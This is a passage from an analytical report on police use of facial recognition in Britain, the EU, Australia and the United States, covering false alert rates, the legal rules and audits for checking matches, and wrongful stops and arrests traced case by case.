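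Police also became suspicious of people who set off no alert but seemed to be avoiding the cameras. In Romford, an officer saw someone avoiding the cameras, photographed that person with a handheld device and made an arrest. A Computer Weekly reporter saw police stop two other people who had covered their faces near the van. Fussey and Murray point out that in a research trial, avoiding the cameras would simply be a refusal to take part, but police may see it as a reason for suspicion.

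Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* reviews this research alongside a September 2025 paper by the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li. Yeung and Li argue that an alert alone does not give an officer reasonable suspicion, the legal basis for detaining someone, because the match may be wrong. Their paper strengthens the legal side of the argument, but the article reports no new observations of what operators do and still relies on the fieldwork in London and Wales. That fieldwork remains good evidence of how a human check can fail, but it can't establish how often the check fails with today's software and procedures.

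### Far fewer false alerts

The Metropolitan Police now reports very few false alerts. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The deployments led to 962 arrests. Its later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts "last year", again from more than three million faces, and over 2,100 arrests in all.

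Wrong stops have become far less common since the trials, when 14 of the 22 people stopped had been misidentified. If each of the 962 arrests in 2024–25 followed a stop, the six wrong stops that year were at most about 0.6% of all stops. South West Londoner, a local news site, calculated from deployment records that the share of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. At that rate, ten false alerts would mean roughly 1,800 alerts in the year, although the two periods may not match exactly.

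Better software and higher thresholds probably account for most of the improvement. The trials used a threshold of 0.55, compared with the 0.6 that POST gave for some police systems in 2026. There is no sign that operators have become much better at spotting false matches. Of the ten false alerts in 2024–25, six led officers to approach the wrong person, so the human check stopped only four. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and stricter settings may leave operators with only the closest lookalikes, as in Edakoth's experiment.

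Eight of the ten people falsely matched were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Interpreting that share requires knowing the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras, because the Met chooses where to deploy them and the mix varies greatly across London. Even with that information, ten cases would leave a good deal of uncertainty.

Most people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*. That is a fair objection to the scale of the surveillance, but it doesn't mean that most alerts were errors, because watchlists also include people who must obey court orders. In July 2025, for example, an alert led officers to a registered sex offender in Lewisham who had breached an order by using software that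 hid his internet history. If he had obeyed the order, the alert would have been just as accurate but would not have led to an arrest.

Police in Essex have reported no false matches since they resumed deployments in April 2026. In 22 deployments, the system scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests. Biometric Update took these figures from an announcement by the system's supplier, Corsight, which has an interest in a good result.

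The absence of false matches is surprising, because the false alert rate that the National Physical Laboratory estimated for a watchlist of 18,000 would have produced about 60 false alerts among that many faces. Essex may use a far smaller watchlist, which would reduce the expected number in proportion, and the supplier has adjusted the software since the test. The company may also have counted a match as false only if officers stopped someone and found that the match was wrong.

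### The choice of denominator

The errors in Western Australia's 2026 police trial can seem negligible or significant, depending on whether they are divided by faces scanned or by alerts. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, gives interim figures of more than 905,000 faces scanned, 209 alerts and eight incorrect alerts. The police published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is eight divided by the number of faces. Dividing by the number of alerts gives 3.8%, or about one alert in 26.

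Both rates are correct. The first matters to passers-by and anyone assessing the cameras' effect on the public, while the second matters to an officer deciding whether to approach someone. An officer who had seen only the first rate might think an alert was almost certain to be right.

The two rates are linked by the number of faces scanned for each alert, in this case about 4,330:

share of alerts that are false = false alerts per face × faces per alert

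Police get fewer alerts per face scanned when few people in the crowd are on the watchlist or look like someone who is, even if the software and the operators are no better. The Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that deployments at the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. That is about one alert for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,700 over the whole trial.

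These are the published counts, with each denominator:

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | Reported false alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | about 1,800 (estimate) | 10 | 0.0003% | about 0.6% |
| Essex since April 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Western Australia, interim | over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
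| Western Australia, final | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The disagreement over denominators goes back to the early British trials. Campaigners compared alerts with confirmed identifications and calculated that 98% of police matches were false. Supporters divided false alerts by all the faces scanned and got a tiny percentage. Fussey and Murray show that the error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In the London trials, the software's error rate was 38% if an error is any match that an operator rejects, the definition used in the Welsh evaluation. The rate was 64% of stops if an error is any stop of the wrong person, and 81% of alerts if it is any alert that police never confirmed as right.

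Under the definition based on operators' verdicts, an operator who accepted every alert would reduce the software's measured error rate to zero, even if many of the matches were wrong.

Published figures can also disagree on basic counts. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* and Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide* both report 33 alerts in the first week of the Australian trial, but the first reports two incorrect alerts and the second reports one. The error rate was therefore either 6% or 3% of alerts.

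### Alerts without an outcome

Thirty of the 173 alerts in Essex did not lead to an intervention, and the announcement gives no reason. Officers may have lost the person or been busy with somebody else, or the same person may have set off two alerts. If operators dismissed any of the 30 as wrong, those should count as false alerts under the College of Policing's definition, and the false alert total would no longer be zero. If they dismissed none, they accepted every match the software made. The value of the human check is hard to judge without knowing which happened.

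The final figures from Western Australia have a smaller gap of the same kind. The 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders identified, ten welfare checks and nine incorrect alerts add up to 287 of the 292 alerts. In the first week, the same categories added up to more than the number of alerts, so some people probably belong to more than one category, and the real gap may be larger.

No force's headline figures include false rejections. The London figures give a rough upper limit if the Met counts every dismissed alert as false, as the College's definition requires. Of the ten people counted as falsely matched, officers left only four alone, so operators could have wrongly dismissed at most four correct matches in the year. This would mean that operators missed few suspects, but also that they accepted nearly all of about 1,800 alerts. The limit doesn't hold if the Met records doubtful or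 abandoned alerts in some other way.

More detailed records would settle much of this. Fussey and colleagues note that South Wales Police redesigned operators' logbooks for facial recognition because of problems with the data in them. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2021, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens asked for monitoring of how often, and in what circumstances, officers depart from the software's advice. Arrest counts don't show this because they leave out every alert that an operator rejected.

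The published totals also contain little about the people officers wrongly stopped. The Met gives the length of its six conversations but not whether officers asked for fingerprints, searched anyone or made clear that the person could leave. Some stops last much longer. Officers held the campaigner Shaun Thompson for about half an hour after a false alert. People stopped for avoiding the cameras don't appear in the totals because there was no alert to count.

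Forces often emphasise that no false alert has led to an arrest. South Wales Police made this claim in 2018, according to Statewatch (2018), when most of its alerts were wrong. Officers usually check a person's identity before an arrest, so the claim is mainly evidence that identity checks work and provides little evidence about the operator's judgement before the stop. Whether the claim is true also depends on how a force classifies cases like the one in Soho, where the software matched the wrong person and officers then arrested that person for something else.

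## Rules for acting on a match and how far police follow them

Police figures cover alerts and arrests but not most of the decisions in between. Laws, court rulings and police guidance set rules for those decisions, mainly about who must check a match and what else officers need before they act on it. Inspectors and journalists have found officers in Britain and the United States acting on matches without the further evidence that guidance or their own department's policy requires, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

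### What the law requires of the person who checks

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act (2024), nobody may act on an identification from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Such systems include live cameras and searches of stored faces. The rule will bind police forces in the EU only when the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect.

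Even then, some forces may be exempt, because the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A member state can therefore let its police rely on one person. Even if a state drops the second check, the Act still forbids police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's output. But an officer who has glanced at both pictures could claim that the decision did not rest solely on the software.

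If two people judged independently, and each did as well as Edakoth's volunteers did with the hardest pairs, they would both accept only 4% of wrong matches, but also only 45% of right ones (0.67 × 0.67). A government could reasonably decide that this loses too many suspects in urgent cases. Article 14(5) specifies that the two people check separately, which matters because a second officer who knows the first one's answer will probably catch fewer mistakes.

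In Britain, the Court of Appeal considered police officers' checks of matches in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the leading case on live facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of the cameras in Cardiff. One issue was whether the force had met its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. The force pointed out that officers checked every match before anyone acted on it.

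The judges held that this was not enough, because the duty concerns how a public body makes decisions, and a check at the end cannot replace an inquiry into whether the software is biased. They added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, as criminal courts know from long experience with eyewitnesses. The court ruled that the force had failed in its duty because it had never tried to find out whether its software had an unacceptable bias.

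The judgment did not establish that the software was biased, and it set no standard for how accurate the human check must be. A force could probably satisfy this part of the judgment by testing the algorithm thoroughly without testing the operators, even though the judges had pointed out that operators can make mistakes.

### Intelligence, not evidence

According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a match from a retrospective search goes through two people, the operator and the investigating officer, before any arrest. Police are supposed to treat the match as *intelligence*, meaning information that can direct an investigation but does not prove who somebody is.

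In England and Wales, calling a match intelligence keeps it from serving as proof of identity at a trial, but doesn't clearly make it unlawful to arrest someone because of it. An officer needs reasonable suspicion to make an arrest, and material that is inadmissible in court can contribute to that suspicion. Suspects' main protection is the instruction to make further inquiries first, which comes from guidance rather than an Act of Parliament.

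The College of Policing's guidance on live facial recognition likewise leaves the decision to approach someone to an officer. But at a live deployment the person is walking past, so officers can get corroboration only by stopping the person and asking who they are. Only good judgement about the faces can therefore prevent a wrongful stop, although a requirement for other evidence can still prevent a wrongful arrest.

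Detroit has a much stricter rule for retrospective searches. In June 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. Under the settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone solely on a facial recognition result, or on a result followed directly by a photo line-up. They may hold such a line-up only if independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The department also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. It must audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

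The restriction on line-ups is the most useful part of the settlement. It stops detectives from relying on a witness's pick as corroboration, which is the problem Argueta and colleagues measured. Detectives must instead have evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face.

### The law Britain is planning

The British government intends to replace what it calls a "vast patchwork system" of legal requirements. It consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 13,845 responses, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. Many respondents wanted police to use the technology only when less intrusive methods would not work.

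The government replied on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies, and a single independent body to monitor and enforce them. In extreme cases, this body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The government will also consult the body in writing a legal code of practice.

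None of this is law yet, and as of 17 November the government had not laid the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, before Parliament. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plans but asks which safeguards will go into the Act and which into the code, how national technical and operational standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. He had also seen differences in practice between forces at recent live deployments.

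The government has announced that police technologies will have to undergo rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The announcement includes no similar promise about the officers who check the matches, although it quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who is reassured that a real officer will make the final decision. The code of practice could still include such a promise.

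The watchdog would also need better records than the government has now. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government has acknowledged keeping no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live facial recognition.

### What inspectors found in England and Wales

The fullest evidence on whether British police follow the existing guidance comes from *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, a report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned the report in November 2025, and it appeared a year later.

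In March and April 2026, inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces: the Metropolitan Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria, Surrey and the British Transport Police. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes their main finding about investigators, that experienced ones generally understood the limits of the technology and the need to corroborate a match, but less experienced ones often did not. Some didn't know that a match was intelligence and that they had to make further inquiries before taking enforcement action.

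This misunderstanding affected real cases. According to Biometric Update, investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. Inspectors found that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, so an average across all investigators would understate the problem. Suppose half of investigators misunderstand the rule but make three-quarters of the requests. If both groups' searches are equally likely to produce a match, three in every four matches would go to someone who misunderstands the rule. Investigators who have recently joined may benefit most from a quick identification, and may have seen fewer promising leads turn out to be wrong.

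Training did little to correct this, because most of the guidance and training was for the operators who search the Police National Database rather than the investigators who receive the results and make the later, more serious decision. Even some licensed users of the technology did not fully understand it. Some forces had their own policies and safeguards, but others relied on limited national guidance, which HMICFRS thinks makes inconsistent decisions and misunderstandings more likely.

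The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the report found that some officers treated the software's "probability scoring" as entirely accurate and failed to make further inquiries. The group mistakes the similarity score for a probability, but the other accounts support its concern about missing inquiries.

Inspectors also found custody photographs that police should have deleted but could still search. Keeping them is unfair to the people pictured, who may have no connection with crime beyond an old arrest, and adds possible lookalikes to every search.

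### Audits that forces did not carry out

National rules require each force to audit at least 1% of its retrospective search records. LBC reports these figures, which the inspectors took from the National Police Chiefs' Council, the body that coordinates police forces:

| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited more than 1% of records | 10 |
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
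| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |

The categories add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales, so they probably don't overlap. In that case, 12 forces met or exceeded the requirement and 31 could not show that they had. LBC's statement that two forces audited the correct number is accurate but makes compliance look worse than it was, because another ten audited more than required. Some of the 22 forces with missing or incomplete returns may also have carried out audits.

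A 1% audit would find few mistakes in a small force even if everyone complied. Two forces each made over 25,000 search requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. If one record in 100 contained a serious fault, an audit of 250 records (1% of 25,000) would have a 92% chance of including at least one faulty record, but an audit of nine records (1% of 900) would have only a 9% chance. Small forces would do better to audit a fixed minimum number, or every search that led to an arrest.

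Inspectors also found that forces generally could not show that retrospective facial recognition had improved their performance, and often lacked the information to evaluate its contribution to investigations. The inspectors praised West Yorkshire Police's FaceReveal software, which manages and analyses search cases.

### Sixteen recommendations, and the limits of an inspection

HMICFRS made 16 recommendations, and Biometric Update describes the main ones. By mid-2027, every force should have a policy on retrospective searches, and officials should have carried out more assessments of the risks to personal data and reviewed the audit requirements. The College of Policing should review database users' training and add facial recognition guidance to investigators' national training. The Home Office should consider new legislation and require a statutory code of practice, and the National Police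 Chiefs' Council should set rules for what forces tell the public.

The Council should decide by the end of 2027 what information forces must record, so officials can assess how effective searches are and what results from them. The government should set up independent oversight of every police use of facial recognition. The Home Office should introduce a national facial recognition system, with mandatory training for its users.

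Training investigators most directly addresses the misunderstanding that inspectors found. Better records could eventually do more, because a force could use them to check whether training had changed what investigators do. A force cannot currently tell careful decisions from lucky ones, and recording only arrests and charges would not change that. The records would also need to include the evidence an investigator had at the time of an arrest, the candidates that operators rejected, and any match that later proved wrong.

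The inspection is strong evidence that some officers act on uncorroborated matches, but it does not measure how many do. The seven forces were not a random sample of the country, and "a small number of cases" is given without a total. The inspectors could not count undocumented decisions. Forces also knew they were being inspected, which may have encouraged staff to describe the procedure they were supposed to follow.

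An inspector also can't tell from a case file whether an operator chose the right face, unless other evidence in the file establishes who the person was. A file might contain a confirmed match, two signatures and proper further inquiries even if the operator chose the wrong face. HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether bias in the algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. There may have been no such arrests, or police records may have been too poor to identify them.

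### What database users know

The Home Office published a survey of police users alongside the inspection. Biometric Update reports that 779 users of the Police National Database answered, or 13% of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this.

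These results are worrying because people who use the database should know the rule better than most officers. But the true share of users who don't know it could be very different from a third, because users chose whether to reply and 87% did not. The margin of error for a random sample of 779, about three percentage points, therefore doesn't apply.

The third of respondents who were wrong or unsure about the rule make up only about 4% of all eligible users. The share among all eligible users could therefore be anywhere from about 4%, if everyone who didn't reply knows the rule, to 91%, if none of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but a larger sample of the same kinds of people would not remove the uncertainty. Users interested in facial recognition may have been more willing to reply, which would make the survey too optimistic, but so may users unhappy with their training, which would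 make it too pessimistic.

The "wrong or unsure" group also combines people who may behave differently. An unsure officer might ask a colleague before arresting anyone, but one who wrongly believes that a match proves identity has no reason to ask. Officers who answer the survey correctly may still skip the further inquiries when they are busy. The Home Office could learn more by giving a random sample of investigators a realistic case with a match in it and asking what they would do next.

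### A threshold raised and lowered in a month

After the National Physical Laboratory found demographic bias in the Police National Database's algorithm in 2024, police raised the threshold, which reduced both false and successful matches. In November 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change. Later that month, it lowered the threshold in response to what it called operational feedback.

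*Facial Recognition*, a page by the civil rights group Liberty, claims that some forces lobbied to keep using a system they knew to be biased because "the more accurate version produced fewer matches". That version used a higher threshold, which was more accurate only in that it produced fewer false matches. But Liberty is right that returning to the lower threshold restored a setting with a known bias.

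An invented example shows what police were choosing between. Suppose officers make 1,000 searches and the person they want is in the database in 100 of them. At the low threshold, the software returns the right person in 90 of those 100 searches and a wrong candidate in 90 of the other 900. At the high threshold, it returns 70 right people and nine wrong ones. Operators accept 80% of the right candidates and 20% of the wrong ones, with these results:

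| Threshold | Right names passed to investigators | Wrong names passed to investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72 | 18 |
| High | 56 | about 2 |

Lowering the threshold in this example produces 16 more correct leads and about 16 more incorrect ones. If investigators always look for other evidence before acting, each incorrect lead takes up some police time and means that officers make inquiries about an innocent person, which could be acceptable in return for finding 16 more suspects. But if investigators sometimes arrest people on the match alone, some of the innocent people will be locked up. Whether a low threshold is acceptable therefore depends on how reliably investigators follow the rule on corroboration, and the inspection found that they don't always follow it.

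Operational feedback is also likely to favour a low threshold. Officers notice at once when searches that used to give them a name return nothing, but they may never learn that a name they received was wrong, especially if the case goes no further. The innocent person may not know about the search and so be unable to complain. The Council could have corrected for this by counting how many candidates investigators later ruled out at each threshold, but many forces did not keep this information.

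The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, did not know about the bias either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of the problem only the week before. She called this disappointing because the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police had raised and lowered the threshold about a year earlier.

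Forces can start using the replacement algorithm in 2027. Until then, people are the main protection against the old one's mistakes. That protection looks doubtful, because nearly two-thirds of the database users who answered the survey could recall no training in the past year.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office has published five audits of police facial recognition, covering Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire, Greater Manchester and, in a single audit, South Wales and Gwent. Auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. They made 107 recommendations, of which forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

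Audit results were better for live cameras than for retrospective searches. In the two most recent audits, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester both received a "reasonable" rating for live use. West Yorkshire received the same rating for retrospective searches, but Greater Manchester's was only "limited", because it had no policy for searching the Police National Database and had not defined responsibilities. Forces may document live use better because each deployment happens in public and needs a senior officer's authorisation, while a retrospective search takes place at a desk and attracts much less attention.

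Biometric Update's headline describes police as mostly compliant. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* is less favourable, reporting a "mixed picture" and a need for significant improvements. Both descriptions fit the ratings, which cover compliance with data protection law, such as having a lawful basis for using people's images. The ratings don't measure how well a force's operators judge faces, so a force could be rated well even if its operators accept too many wrong matches.

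Some of the recommendations would help with that problem. Auditors told forces to log every use, set standards for image quality and check accuracy regularly. Liberty reports that some forces have searched with photofits, composite pictures built from a witness's description. If so, image standards are overdue, because the software searches for the person who most resembles the witness's memory, and an operator comparing that person with the photofit can confirm only that the two look alike.

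The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) also calls on all forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes. It mentions technology design, training data and the make-up of watchlists as possible causes. Operators and officers can also discriminate, for example by accepting wrong matches more readily for one ethnic group, and a force that tested only for those causes would miss this.

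The audits have other limits. Forces agreed to be audited, so the results may not represent forces with the most to hide. The Metropolitan Police, which has used live facial recognition more than any other force, was still awaiting its audit when the results came out in August 2026. Computer Weekly had earlier asked the regulator why it hadn't started auditing facial recognition sooner, given that the Met first used the technology in 2016, and how police keep unlawfully held custody images out of their watchlists. Computer Weekly reported no answer to the second question.

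### Arrest records in the United States

The best evidence for the United States comes from *Arrested by AI*, a January 2025 Washington Post investigation by Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer. The reporters examined documents from 23 police departments that had detailed records of their facial recognition use. Fifteen of these departments, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own policy. In one police report, an officer described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

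The review examined what officers did, whereas the British survey measured what they knew. The review shows that written policies requiring corroboration did not reliably prevent arrests without it. The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments that made at least one such arrest, so it does not measure how common these arrests were. A large department that runs many searches is also more likely to be counted.

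The 23 departments may not be typical either. Most American police departments keep few records of this kind, and those that do may be more careful than the rest. On the other hand, officers sometimes have corroborating evidence that they don't write down, so its absence from a file doesn't always mean there was none. Leaving it out is still a serious failing, because supervisors and defence lawyers then can't check the reason for the arrest.

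Some campaigners conclude that better rules would not solve the problem. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, argues that police have repeatedly shown they cannot be trusted with the technology. His organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, considers it too dangerous whether or not it is accurate. The Post found that many departments broke their own rules, which partly supports Guariglia's argument. These findings don't show that stricter rules would also fail, because police can ignore an internal policy much more easily than a settlement that a court can enforce.

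### Fewer searches in Detroit

Detroit seems the obvious place to find out whether an enforceable rule works. Its police made 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, the last full year before the settlement, and nine in 2025, the first full year after it. With 91% fewer searches, a false match has far fewer chances to lead to a wrongful arrest.

The fall does not show that detectives now make better decisions about the matches they receive. Suppose that 2% of searches led to an arrest without other evidence, both before and after the settlement. Detroit could then expect two such arrests from the 100 searches in 2023, but there would be an 83% chance of none from the nine in 2025. A year without a wrongful arrest would therefore be very weak evidence about detectives' judgement.

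The effect on safety also depends on which searches the police gave up. If detectives stopped searching with blurred pictures, or in cases with no other evidence, the remaining searches would be less risky and the settlement would have improved at least the decision to search. If they searched less only to avoid paperwork, they may have given up good searches along with bad ones, leaving some offenders unidentified. To find out which happened, the department would have to compare, across both years, the quality of the images and the other evidence detectives had before each search and each arrest.

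In England and Wales, the inspectorate recommended greater use of facial recognition in 2025, and the National Police Chiefs' Council welcomed the advice, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. UK searches have since grown from about 250,000 in 2024 to more than 300,000 a year. If the share of searches that lead to a wrongful arrest stays the same, wrongful arrests will also rise by at least a fifth. Investigators will have to make better decisions to prevent that increase.

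## Wrongful stops and arrests traced step by step

Individual cases can show how a wrong match got past everyone who should have caught it, which inspections and surveys rarely show. In five of the six main cases below, police arrested an innocent person after a retrospective search. In the sixth, they stopped a man after a live alert. Much of the detail comes from people who have sued or complained about the police, and courts have tested little of it.

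### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge station set off an alert for Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer with a charity that tries to keep young people away from violence. The software had matched him to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, record that the brother was wanted for breaching his bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

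A false match between brothers is about the hardest kind for an operator to spot, apart from one between twins. According to the judgment, the officers did doubt that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them his passport photograph on his phone and they considered the police computer record about his brother.

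Big Brother Watch, which supported Thompson's legal case, says officers held him for over 20 minutes, checked him for scars and tattoos, and repeatedly demanded fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents. Tech Policy Press puts the stop at 30 minutes and reports that officers told him he was a "wanted man".

The officers' behaviour seems closer to the presumption to intervene that Fussey and Murray saw in the early London trials than to simple trust in the software, because their doubts led them to ask Thompson for proof instead of letting him go. The police already held the record that helped to end the stop, so reading it sooner might have shortened it.

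The Met paid Thompson a settlement under an agreement reached in December 2024. By then, he and Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, had also challenged the live facial recognition policy the force had adopted that September. They lost on 21 April 2026. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the claim concerned only the new policy, and whether it gave officers too much discretion over where and against whom to use the cameras. The court did not rule on the stop itself, which took place more than six months before the policy existed. After the judgment, Big Brother Watch said that Thompson was seeking to appeal.

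### Robert Williams, the ninth of 243

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he did not commit. The probe image was a surveillance still that his lawyers called "woefully substandard", according to the technology site techyes. Argueta and colleagues note that a Michigan State Police examiner reviewed the 243 candidates and chose the one ranked ninth.

The software ranked eight other people as more similar to the thief than Williams. The examiner chose Williams over them, and that choice made him a suspect. The thief may not have been among the 243.

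A witness then picked Williams from a photo line-up. This seemed to confirm the examiner's choice, but it depended on the same resemblance. Williams had been driving home from work during the theft. Police held him for 30 hours. The department later acknowledged "sloppy investigative work", and the prosecutor's office apologised and said he could have the case removed from his record. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and accepted the restrictions on arrests and line-ups described earlier.

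### Porcha Woodruff and the old photograph

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after running a facial recognition search on an image from surveillance video. The software returned an old booking photograph of her. Police then showed the victim a line-up that used her picture from an old driving licence instead of the booking photograph, although a newer licence photograph existed. The victim picked her.

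Showing the victim a different photograph of Woodruff from the one the software had found was a weak safeguard, because if she resembled the carjacker in one picture, she probably did in others too. A recent photograph would at least have tested whether she looked like the carjacker at the time of the crime.

The best evidence in Woodruff's favour was that she was eight months pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the suspect in the surveillance footage was not. The victim's description did not mention a pregnancy either. Anyone who met Woodruff before deciding to arrest her would have had good reason to doubt the match. Police detained her for 11 hours, and the charges were later dismissed.

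### Alvi Choudhury and the officers' own judgement

In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. They suspected him of a burglary in a town 100 miles away after a retrospective search matched him to a man in security camera footage. According to Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*, Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger and had different features. Police held him for ten hours, or nine according to Big Brother Watch. He is seeking damages from Thames Valley Police and from Hampshire Constabulary, the force for the area where he lives.

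Thames Valley Police have apologised for the distress but deny that the arrest was unlawful or that racial profiling influenced it. They say facial recognition provided intelligence but did not determine the arrest, which was based on the "investigating officers' own visual assessment" that Choudhury matched the man in the footage. Choudhury says the police admitted to him that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the technology. Both statements could be true, since biased software could have suggested an innocent man and the officers could then have agreed with the match.

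The force's explanation is meant to show that people, not software, made the decision, but it also suggests that nothing else linked Choudhury to the burglary. The officers compared the same two faces as the software, so their agreement did not corroborate the match. Seeing the software's result may also have made them more willing to accept the match, as the label "same person" did for volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment, even if the officers believe they made up their own minds.

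Officers need only reasonable suspicion to make an arrest, so a court could find the arrest lawful even though Choudhury was innocent.

### Kimberlee Williams and a search by a stranger

Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she says she had never visited. This account comes from her lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who complained to three Maryland police departments in April 2026.

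A woman impersonated customers at several bank branches and withdrew thousands of dollars. The bank's investigator sent a security camera picture of her to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. According to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, someone on the list ran the picture through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The detectives therefore could not judge how reliable the search was. Which software was used and how many candidates it returned are not publicly known.

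The bank passed the name to detectives in three counties, but told only Montgomery County police that it came from facial recognition software. The ACLU says the detectives compared photographs themselves and made no further inquiries, although Williams had no ties to Maryland and was in Oklahoma at the time of the crimes.

When Montgomery County police applied for a warrant to arrest Williams, the detective did not disclose the facial recognition search, according to the ACLU of Maryland. He wrote that Williams had been "identified" and that he had confirmed this by comparing a picture of the suspect with an older photograph of her. If that is right, the judge, who might otherwise have caught the mistake, had no reason to ask who had run the search or whether the suspect just looked like Williams.

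Police arrested Williams on 23 June 2021, after a routine identity check at a military base where she and her daughter were delivering food. She spent 23 days in an Oklahoma jail and more than three months in the Montgomery County jail. Prosecutors there dropped their charges in October, but she spent two more months in another Maryland jail on the other counties' charges. Those cases ended in December. All three prosecutions came from one unverified name, but they could easily have looked like three separate reasons to suspect her.

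### Jalil Richardson and pictures that criminals supply

In June 2026, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida arrested Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, while investigating a stolen car. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, which relies on a local television report, says a deputy used facial recognition to compare a suspect in surveillance video with a forged Georgia identity card used to sell the car. The software identified Richardson with a figure of 85%, probably a similarity score.

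Richardson says nobody contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida before the officer obtained a warrant. He lost his job and custody of his children. Argueta and colleagues list his case among those in which a witness wrongly picked the suspect from a line-up, but the news account mentions no line-up. If there was one, police had slightly more evidence than the facial recognition match, but all of it was still based on his face.

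It is also unclear whose photograph was on the forged card. If the forger used a real picture of Richardson, the software could have identified the face correctly, and the mistake would have been to assume that the person pictured had sold the car.

Something similar did happen in another Jacksonville case. A sex offender used two photographs from a stranger's Facebook page while trying to meet someone he believed was a 13-year-old girl. An undercover officer received the photographs, and a search returned the stranger, a supermarket assistant manager, whom police arrested. After the manager posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, including a baby.

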